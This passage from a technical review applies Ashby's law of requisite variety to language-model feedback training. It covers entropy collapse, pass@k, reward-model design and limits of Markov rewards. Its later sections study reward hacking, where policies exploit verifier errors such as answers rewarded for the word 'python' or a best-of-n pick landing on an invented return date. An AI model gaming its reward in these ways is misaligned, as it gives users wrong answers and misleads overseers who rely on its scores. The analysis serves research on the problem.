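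The measure of diversity across prompts has a serious limitation as evidence about regulation, because the score would stay the same if each of the 500 summaries were matched with the wrong post. It is evidence that a policy can produce many different texts, but not that it produces them for the right posts. Low-quality texts can also raise the score. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting diversity only among outputs that reach a quality threshold, which is closer to Ashby's acceptable set.

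### Entropy collapse

Much of the later work follows the loss of variety while training is still going on. At each point in a reply, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines policy entropy as the average of

−log π(next token | prompt and text so far),

where π is the probability that the policy assigns to the token it chooses. The prompt stands behind the bar, so this measures variety within a prompt. A policy can have very low entropy and still answer a thousand prompts in a thousand different ways.

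Entropy tends to fall because training makes rewarded replies more likely. They then appear more often in the next round and receive more reward, while the alternatives appear less often. *What Broke & Why* (2026) records a run in which the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Ganqu Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven openly available models. According to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and brought 76% of the eventual gain in performance. Performance R (here not the regulator) closely followed the formula

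R = −a exp(H) + b,

where H is the policy entropy and a and b are constants fitted to the data. With H at zero, performance reaches its ceiling of b − a. If the formula holds, a model pays for its gains in entropy and stops improving when it has none left.

Some evidence suggests that the collapse itself holds training back. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compares a method that keeps entropy stable with GRPO, a common algorithm that judges each reply against others to the same prompt. Under GRPO, entropy was largely gone after about 175 steps, and the test score levelled off at around the same point. With the entropy-preserving method, the score kept rising. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training library, reports that an entropy-control method from Cui's group beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% on a 32-billion-parameter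 one. This may be because, as in the four-reply example, an algorithm that compares replies has no differences to learn from when every sampled reply to a prompt is the same.

However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two depends heavily on the task, so the formula is not a general law. Entropy can also be too high. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise obscures the learning signal. Average entropy can also hide where the useful variety is, because a few high-entropy "forking tokens" disproportionately influence the diversity of a model's reasoning, according to research cited in *R^3* (2026).

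Low entropy is thus a warning about further training, but it does not by itself show that a policy has too few responses for the situations it meets in use. An assistant that always gives the right reply and one that always gives the same wrong reply both have an entropy of zero.

### Whether training adds responses or concentrates them

If feedback training only makes some of the starting model's replies more likely, it cannot add a response that the starting model lacked. Researchers have argued about this mainly using mathematics and programming problems, where a program rather than a person checks the answer. They use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

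Suppose a starting model, or base model, solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A user who asks once is better off on average, although the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of several sizes and families, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts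 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve.

With so many attempts, a base model could guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The team also checked whether the trained model's low entropy explained the result, by making its output more random until its entropy matched the base model's. This narrowed the gap a little but did not close it.

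Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that overall pass@256 falls but argue that the fall can hide new abilities. Training typically samples eight answers to each problem. If one is right, the estimated chance of success is one in eight, which already implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often. In their run, the last fifteen of twenty passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

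The argument is a little too strong, because one success in eight can be luck. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of batches of eight attempts will include a success, but its pass@256 is only 92%. Chen and colleagues also tested the idea without relying on this estimate. They trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Since there was no correct answer to reward, the updates presumably worked by making failed attempts less likely and other answers more likely. Chen and colleagues also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training. This is weaker evidence, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

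The length of training also seems to matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 when sampled 64 times on each. The paper attributes most of the gain from short training to better formatting, but finds that sustained training also modestly improves reasoning. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger-scale training could eventually surpass the base model.

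*Select and Improve* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of requisite variety. The researchers taught one model to reason forwards, another to reason backwards and a third to do both, then trained all three with reinforcement learning. Forward reasoning suited one type of problem and backward reasoning the other. The models with one strategy kept their accuracy of about 80% on somewhat longer problems, but then levelled off at about 60% and 50%, with almost no improvement on the type of problem that did not suit their strategy. The model with both strategies did better because it could learn which to use on which problems. Reinforcement learning turned that model's intrinsic variety into effective variety, but did not give the other two the strategy they lacked.

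The evidence supports a qualified version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Feedback training of the usual length mostly makes a policy use responses it could already produce, and it can make others practically unreachable. It can also add new ones, especially when developers train on problems the policy still fails. When a policy has too few distinct responses, training it on a stronger model's worked solutions is a more dependable remedy. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, this raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

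### Ample variety and the wrong replies

A policy can have all the variety it needs and still be badly aligned. In an exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, R plays the three-by-three game by answering 1 with γ, 2 with β and 3 with α. R uses all three moves, and each depends on what D did. This keeps the outcome constant at *c*, so R never wins if the target is *a*.

A library assistant could fail in the same way by giving each kind of enquiry its own confident and wrong reply. Requisite variety therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Ashby's law states only that variety is necessary, so even a well-intentioned assistant needs enough distinct replies for the enquiries it meets.

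Chin and colleagues treat alignment of goals as a separate condition for control and argue that it often conflicts with variety. A delivery company that gives its drivers more discretion can cope with more kinds of trouble on the road, but it also gives them more ways to work against its interests. Rules that enforce alignment, in turn, usually reduce effective variety. In Ashby's terms, though, a rule does harm only if it removes the last acceptable response to some situation. Forbidding the library assistant to insult borrowers removes an enormous number of possible replies but still leaves a good one for every enquiry. If it is forbidden to mention borrowers' accounts, it loses far fewer replies but may have no acceptable answer for someone who asks what they owe.

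## The reward model: which differences it has to register

A policy can have enough different replies available and still use the wrong ones. In feedback training, the reward model's scores largely determine which replies the policy learns to use, so we need to know how many differences those scores must reflect. According to one short argument, the reward model must be as complex as the environment, because a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls, the reward model controls the policy, and the policy's behaviour has to be as varied as its environment.

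### Where the argument comes from

The premise about controllers is a loose version of Ashby's law that appears in several papers. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) says a controller must have at least as much variety, or complexity, as what it controls. *Complexity Control* (Mahmoodi, Kerick and colleagues, 2024) states Ashby's law as the requirement that a system governing a larger complex system have a comparable degree of complexity. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires V(R) ≥ V(E) for a regulator R to have complete control of an environment E.

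All three statements leave out buffering and the acceptable set, either of which can lower the requirement far below V(E). In Gershenson's example, a robot that installs four types of screw must tell four situations apart, or six if two new types are added. But if two of the types take the same tool and the same number of turns, the robot can treat them alike.

Another problem with replacing variety with complexity is that Ashby's proof, which counts rows and columns, does not carry over to the complexity measures used by Gershenson and by Mahmoodi and colleagues. Gershenson multiplies a quantity that is highest for a completely random system by one that is highest for a completely orderly system, so both kinds of system have very little complexity. A disturbance that is equally likely to take any of 1,000 values then has almost none, although a regulator may need 1,000 responses to it. Mahmoodi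 and colleagues measure complexity by an exponent that describes the waiting times between events.

Wang and colleagues also require the regulator's internal states to have as much variety as the environment, because an agent cannot respond to a distinction it doesn't represent. This requirement is right only for distinctions that call for different responses. Their regulator is the policy, so their theorem sets no requirement for a reward model.

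A related worry about reward models does not rely on Ashby. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward over every possible pair of prompt and output. People can judge only a tiny fraction of these pairs, so the reward model has to generalise accurately to the rest. This requirement does not settle how complex the scoring rule has to be. Chaudhari and colleagues even assume a network flexible enough to fit all its training data perfectly. Such a network can still be wrong about other pairs, because many scoring rules fit the same judgements and almost all of them give wrong scores elsewhere. Making the network more complex would not by itself pick out the right rule. The paper also explains that developers train a separate reward model partly because they expect scoring to be easier to learn than writing, which is nearly the opposite of the belief.

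### Signal levels, partition and specification cost

A reward model can be complex in at least three senses. Its *signal levels* are the different values the reward can take. Its *partition* is how it groups outcomes, treating those in one group as equally good. Its *specification length* is the number of bits needed to pick out its scoring rule from those that were possible beforehand.

In the help desk with 64 kinds of request and 16 stock replies, the judge uses only two signal levels, right and wrong, but the information needed to specify its judgments depends on what is known beforehand. Someone who knows nothing needs 1,024 bits, one for each pair of request and reply, because any marking of the pairs is possible. Someone who already knows that each request has one right reply, and that each reply serves four requests, needs only the 223 bits found earlier. If the company had numbered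 everything so that reply 1 goes with requests 1 to 4, reply 2 with requests 5 to 8, and so on, a single line of instructions would be enough.

| Reward | Signal levels | Partition | Specification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words in the reply, up to 1,000 | 1,000 | replies of equal length together | a short instruction |
| Right or wrong, with requests numbered in order | 2 | 64 right pairs, 960 wrong | a short instruction |
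| Right or wrong, with requests matched arbitrarily | 2 | 64 right pairs, 960 wrong | about 223 bits |

As with the desk, a more varied environment does not by itself require more signal levels. Specifying the reward may take more work, but only if the new situations change which outcomes are acceptable in ways the existing rule does not cover.

An evaluator can be much simpler than what it evaluates, and it doesn't have to match the environment. Ashby gives an example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A buyer tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares the records of their temperatures. One record swings up and down, while the other stays nearly flat. The buyer prefers the bath with the flat record because that record gives no information about the heat and cold that reached the bath. The bath had to counteract every disturbance, but the buyer needed only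 a thermometer and an idea of the right temperature.

The example works because a thermometer shows whether the outcome is acceptable, whatever the disturbance was. To tell whether a library assistant's reply answers the enquiry, the judge has to read the enquiry as well as the reply, and probably the lending rules too.

### Reaching a target on a good-or-bad signal

Ashby also showed that a signal with two levels can steer a system to an acceptable state. He imagined two connected machines, T and R. R receives the signal "good" when T is in an acceptable state and "bad" otherwise. R keeps changing while the signal is "bad" and stays as it is when the signal is "good". The pair can come to rest only when both machines are at rest, so it can stop only where T is in an acceptable state. Ashby called R a *vetoer* because it prevents T from settling anywhere else. The signal needs only two levels,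 however many states T has. The pair could circle for ever among unacceptable states, but the designer can make this risk as small as desired by giving R many states and some chance of moving from any one to any other.

Ashby built the homeostat from interacting magnets, with a relay between them and a published table of random numbers. While the signal is "bad", the relay lets numbers through, and these change how the magnets affect each other. When the signal turns "good", the relay blocks the numbers and the machine keeps its current arrangement. An observer who could not see the table would think the machine was searching at random and keeping what it found. The random numbers supply the variety, and the signal determines only whether the search continues. Similarly, in feedback training, random sampling supplies different replies, and the reward determines which of them become more likely.

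The telephone exchange is an even simpler case. A selector tries one line after another until it finds a free one. With 100 lines there are 2^100 possible patterns of engaged and free lines, a variety of 100 bits. The selector finds a free line in every pattern except the one in which all lines are engaged, and at each step it receives only "engaged" or "free". It needs 100 different responses, one for each line, because any line might be the only free one. But 100 responses have a variety of 6.6 bits, far less than the 100 bits of the disturbance.

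Searching with so simple a signal can be slow. In one of Ashby's exercises, someone has to find a particular card in a shuffled pack of 52, learning from each card only whether it is the right one. Going through the pack in order takes 26.5 cards on average, while drawing at random and returning each wrong card takes 52. If only one state in a million is acceptable, a random search will need a million attempts on average, so a system that is certain to reach its target eventually may be useless in practice.

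### Few hints and a clear view

Ashby's vetoer depends on connections that turn every state of T into the correct signal. He illustrates this with the children's game "Hot or Cold", in which a blindfolded Tom has to find a hidden object. Rob can see the object and tells Tom whether he is getting warmer or colder, which is enough to guide him there.

Suppose the object lies on one of 4,096 floor tiles, so its position has a variety of 12 bits. If Rob says only "warmer" or "colder", each hint carries at most one bit. But to choose the right word, Rob has to see which tile the object is on and watch Tom's movements. If Rob wore a blindfold as well, he could say the same two words just as often, but Tom would learn nothing from them. Similarly, giving the right signal can take a lot of perception or knowledge even when the reward model has few signal levels. The same is true for the people whose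 judgements train the model.

This is probably why the belief about reward models is attractive. But Rob can ignore the colour of the carpet and anything else that has no bearing on whether Tom's last move brought him closer. Similarly, a reward model has to register only the differences that should change the score. If it scores replies about reserved books, it has to register whether the book is reserved and what the library's rule is, but it can ignore the title unless the rule depends on it.

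### When two outcomes may share a reward

Two outcomes may share a reward if giving them the same score leaves the best policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which two reward functions are equivalent only if they rank every pair of policies the same way. They use it because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

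Suppose a borrower asks to renew a book, and the assistant cannot tell whether somebody has reserved it. It can give renewal instructions or write "please ask at the desk". The instructions solve the problem 70% of the time, but lead to a small fine 20% of the time and a large fine 10% of the time. Asking at the desk always causes a delay. The library values a solved problem at 10, a delay at 6, a small fine at −10 and a large fine at −20.

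| | Library's own values | Both fines scored −10 | Delay and both fines scored −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for the instructions | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Average score for "ask at the desk" | 6 | 6 | −10 |
| Reply with the higher score | ask at the desk | ask at the desk | instructions |

Merging the delay with the fines changes the best reply here, but merging the two fines does not, even though the library thinks one fine is twice as bad as the other. Whether a difference matters depends on how good the outcomes are, which replies are available, and how likely each reply is to lead to each outcome.

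The library values these outcomes at four levels, but even judges limited to "good" and "bad" could convey them. Rescaling the values so that −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1 gives a delay a value of about 0.87 and a small fine 0.33. If 87% of judges call a delay good and 33% call a small fine good, the average verdicts rank the two replies correctly. This takes many verdicts, but again the number of signal levels does not limit what the feedback can express.

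Some changes to a reward function, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number, do not affect which policy is best when the policy is trained on the reward alone. Many training algorithms also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Another harmless change is to add an amount that depends only on the prompt. The policy does not choose the prompts, so this raises or lowers the score of every possible reply together. A reward model therefore need not be able to say whether a good answer about fines is better than a good answer about opening hours. Comparisons would not reveal this anyway. In the usual formula, which Chaudhari and colleagues set out, the probability that a person prefers output o to output o′ for the prompt c is

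σ(R(c, o) − R(c, o′)),

where R is the reward and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An amount added to both rewards cancels out.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study this problem in general in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. They work out which differences between reward functions various kinds of data leave undetermined, and compare these with the differences that don't matter for various uses. The missing amount for each prompt is harmless in training because neither the comparisons nor the best policy depends on it. It would matter if the library used the raw scores to decide which enquiries to pass to a librarian, because the library would then be comparing scores across prompts.

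When a policy takes several steps, even larger changes can be harmless. As Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, recount, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999) examined which added rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. This led them to potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the reward

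γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel exactly. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

A robot that fetches books could get a bonus in this way for approaching the right shelf. If the corridor's potential is 4 points higher than the desk's, and we ignore the discount, walking from the desk to the corridor earns 4 points and walking back loses 4. Without the deduction, the robot could collect points forever by walking back and forth. The shaped and unshaped rewards differ at almost every step but lead to the same best policy, so a reward model doesn't need to reproduce one particular set of numbers.

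### How complicated the boundary can be

The usual correction to the belief is that a reward model need only separate the outcomes that matter, and the help desk and the two fines both support it. But this correction doesn't account for how hard the outcomes are to separate, and the boundary between even two groups can be extremely complicated.

Chaudhari and colleagues mention a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^450 texts of 100 tokens. If any division of these texts into good and bad were possible beforehand, identifying the right one would take one bit per text, or 10^450 bits, which no quantity of human judgements could supply. A reward model can therefore work only because the boundary between good and bad texts has regularities that let judgements of a few texts carry over to others. Ashby would have called this constraint. The boundary is easy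 to follow where thousands of rewordings leave a correct reply correct, but changing "can" to "cannot" may turn a right answer into a wrong one that looks almost identical. The number of places where such a small change matters cannot be worked out from the number of outcomes that matter or the number of groups.

A reward signal with few levels can be easy to send but hard to design. Abel and colleagues studied how to find a reward function that expresses a given task in an environment with finitely many states. Their algorithms find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, but they rely on rewards that can take infinitely many values. When the designer may use only a finite set of values, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

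### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The correction also assumes that what matters is a property of individual outcomes. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks.

Suppose the library wants its assistant to address borrowers either always formally or always informally, with no preference between the two. The assistant answers two enquiries, and the reward model scores each reply separately. Let f₁ and f₂ be the scores for formal replies to the first and second enquiry, and i₁ and i₂ the scores for informal ones. The consistent policies score f₁ + f₂ and i₁ + i₂, and the inconsistent ones score f₁ + i₂ and i₁ + f₂. Both pairs of totals have the same sum, so the two consistent policies cannot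 both score higher than the two inconsistent ones. Finer distinctions between individual replies would not help, because consistency is a relation between replies.

Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested whether a reward function could make exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function. The proportion of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another, although they warn that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

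One remedy is to let the reward depend on more of the history. A reward model that sees both of the assistant's replies together can reward consistency directly. But such a reward is harder to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Most reward models for language models score a complete reply, according to Chaudhari and colleagues, so they can reward consistency within a reply but not between replies to different borrowers.

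The designer may also need to know which environment the agent will face to choose a suitable reward, even though the reward does not need to match the environment's complexity. Abel and colleagues proved that even when a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

How serious these limits are depends on what counts as a task. Skalse and Abate show that if the task is to make one policy optimal, some Markov reward will always do it for a policy that takes a fixed action in each state. If the task is to rank all policies correctly, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three broad classes. One class combines several objectives. A single reward can represent only a weighted sum of them, so it generally cannot express the aim of making the worst-served library branch do as well as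 possible.

Another class involves aversion to risk. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second earns more on average. For a single outcome, the designer could score the 11 points lower. When the total builds up over many steps, rescoring the individual steps does not generally work. The third class concerns what an agent could have done, such as a requirement that it always be able to return to where it started. An agent may obey this without ever going back, so the designer cannot tell from its path alone whether it obeyed.

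### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward. It defines the task, and it can also provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. They studied the first role. For the second, a reward model must do more than put outcomes in the correct order, because the distances between the scores affect how quickly the policy learns.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish a reward model's accuracy from its reward variance. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward model ranks correctly. Reward variance, for a given policy and prompt, is the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the policy's outputs, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled outputs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores,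 while reward variance depends on how far apart they are and how often the policy produces each output.

Suppose a policy gives a good reply half the time and a bad one half the time. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, for a reward variance of 0.25. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, for a variance of 0.0001. Both are perfectly accurate. Multiplying the second model's scores by 50 would remove the difference in variance, so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. A model can still have low variance after this rescaling if it uses most of its range on outputs that the policy rarely produces.

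They analyse policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the policy in the direction that increases its average reward fastest. Their main theorem states that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the true reward and the one used in training. The constant of proportionality depends on the size of the increase, the penalty, the length of the outputs and the network. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 2,500, so the minimum time differs by a factor of about 14. Low variance makes the slope that the algorithm follows very shallow. Razin and colleagues also show that the slope cannot quickly become steeper, so the policy is slow to leave the flat region.

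They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow at raising the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model is fast because it scores one very good output well above all others. It can rank the others almost entirely wrong, as long as the policy already produces the good output often enough to find it. This proof covers a simplified policy in which every output has its own adjustable parameter, and the analysis assumes that the algorithm can calculate the slope exactly, which is impossible for a real language model.

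To test the idea on real models, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, an existing high-quality reward model, in place of human preferences to supply the true reward. They trained five new reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

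| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

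The squeezed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model even worked better than training on the true scores. This advantage ended with longer training, when the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

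After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a few reward models, one of which the researchers deliberately made accurate but low in variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy is still necessary to keep the policy moving in the right direction. If developers use the reward model only to choose the best of several finished replies, the distances between scores don't matter, and a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice.

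The theorem also explains why learning from a good-or-bad signal can be slow. If a share p of the policy's replies are good, a reward of 1 for good replies and 0 for bad ones has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the replies are good but only about 0.001 when one in a thousand is. "Warmer" and "colder" help Tom more than a vetoer's signal would because they distinguish between the moves he is making now, long before he touches the object.

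Since reward variance depends on the policy, the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another very slowly. Razin and colleagues tested this with four publicly available reward models and several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, produced the highest variance for every policy. It also led to the largest gains in its own reward, but not to the highest true reward, because it was inaccurate. The most effective reward model differed between language models and was not always the most accurate one.

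## Why a stronger policy demands finer distinctions from its evaluator

A reward model only has to separate good outcomes from bad ones among *reachable outcomes*, the ones the policy can produce during training or use. If the library assistant never invents a return date, it doesn't matter how the reward model would score an invented one. But training makes high-scoring replies more likely, including bad replies that score highly by mistake. The reward model can therefore need to make more distinctions even when the borrowers, their questions and the library's rules stay the same.

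### One wrong score in a hundred

Suppose the assistant answers an enquiry with one of 100 equally likely replies, 50 of which are good. The reward model scores every good reply 1 and every bad reply 0, except one bad reply that confidently invents a return date, which it scores 1.2. On a sample of the assistant's ordinary replies, the reward model would be right 99% of the time.

The developers now have the assistant write n replies to each enquiry and send the one with the highest score. The borrower gets a good reply if at least one of the n replies is good and none is the invention. The probability of this is 0.99^n − 0.49^n.

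| Replies to choose from | Share of good replies sent | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 93% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.03 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.09 |
| 256 | 8% | 1.18 |

Choosing among six replies makes the assistant much better, but choosing among 256 nearly ruins it, even though the average score keeps rising. The reward model is the same in both cases, but with 256 replies to choose from, it misjudges 92% of those that borrowers receive. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that judge robots' behaviour, also warns that a judge's measured accuracy stops holding once a policy trains against it.

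An error's place in the ranking matters more than the number of errors. If the invention scored 1 instead of 1.2, and the developers broke ties at random, even unlimited sampling would produce a good reply 50 times in 51. If the reward model instead scored the invention correctly but wrongly gave 40 of the good replies 0, its scores would be right only 60% of the time. With enough samples, it would still always pick one of the other ten good replies.

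When one policy learns from many prompts, a reward error can ruin it even if the bad answers score no higher than good ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews research in which a program, called a verifier, checks each answer and supplies the reward. In one case, a verifier wrongly accepted answers because of the word "python", and the share of problems that the policy really solved in one attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar error for answers that opened with "Certainly" left the share at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit an error that worked only half the time, probably because a trick that always works earns more reward on average than honest attempts that succeed 85% of the time, while one that works half the time earns less. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that policies exploited a verifier's errors more when the same error worked on more prompts. The effect disappeared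 when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

### Rewards that leave something out

The invented return date is specific to one reward model. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that a similar decline can be unavoidable when a reward omits something people value. In the paper's model, several attributes describe the state of the world. Increasing any attribute raises a person's utility but uses more of a limited resource, so the attributes cannot all grow together. The system optimises a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.

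The theorem implies that, for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy as far as possible will bring utility to or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. It requires that, for every level u, the possible states with a utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each attribute, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can be optimised without the guaranteed loss.

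Suppose a library has 20 staff hours a day to divide between answering enquiries and checking the answers. Let x and y be the hours above or below ten that go to each task, so that x + y cannot exceed 0. Neglecting either task does harm that doubles with every hour lost:

harm = 2^(−x) + 2^(−y).

Utility is minus the harm. An automatic scheduler gets a reward that rises with x and ignores y.

| Hours answering | Hours checking | Harm |
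|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 | 4.25 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 |
| 20 | 0 | 1,024 |

The scheduler improves the outcome when it moves the first two hours to answering, so someone who watched only the start would conclude that the reward worked. If a rule had reserved eight hours for checking, the harm would never have exceeded its starting level. This is why the theorem requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

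A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weights them slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The policy with the highest average proxy reward then stays in that state.

The NeurIPS meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about whether the paper's results apply to current real-world settings. The concern is reasonable for language models, because the theorem is about optimising a fixed proxy to its limit, and it isn't clear that the qualities of a text compete for one resource as tasks compete for staff hours.

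### Rewards that no policy can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when it would be safe to optimise a proxy by any route and to any extent. Write J(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J̃(π) for its average proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

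If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. But suppose the robot can also act at random. One policy cleans only the kitchen, every time, for a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Another cleans only the attic, half the time, and averages 0.5 on both rewards. The proxy ranks the second policy higher despite its lower true reward, so allowing random policies makes the same proxy hackable.

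Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the policy may randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the choice to near-optimal policies does not change this. With a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always a proxy that is unhackable, informative and different from the true reward. A wider choice of policies therefore leaves fewer safe simplifications of the reward.

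The definition is very strict, since one badly ranked pair counts even if training would never get close to it. Skalse and colleagues accept that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the example of the 100 replies, choosing among 64 is well past the best point but does not yet count as hacking, because 53% is still above 50%, whereas choosing among 256 does count.

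### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they instead used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

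To measure how far the policy had moved from its starting model, they used the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's replies, of

log π(reply | prompt) − log π₀(reply | prompt),

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the starting model. Let d be its square root. For a policy that picks the best of n replies, the gold reward closely followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, it followed d(α − β log d). The curves peak at d = α/(2β) and d = e^(α/β − 1) respectively, so a smaller β lets optimisation go further before it does harm. The first formula also passed a real test: Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

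Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, though the trend was less regular than for model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps.

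### More optimisation and more capable models

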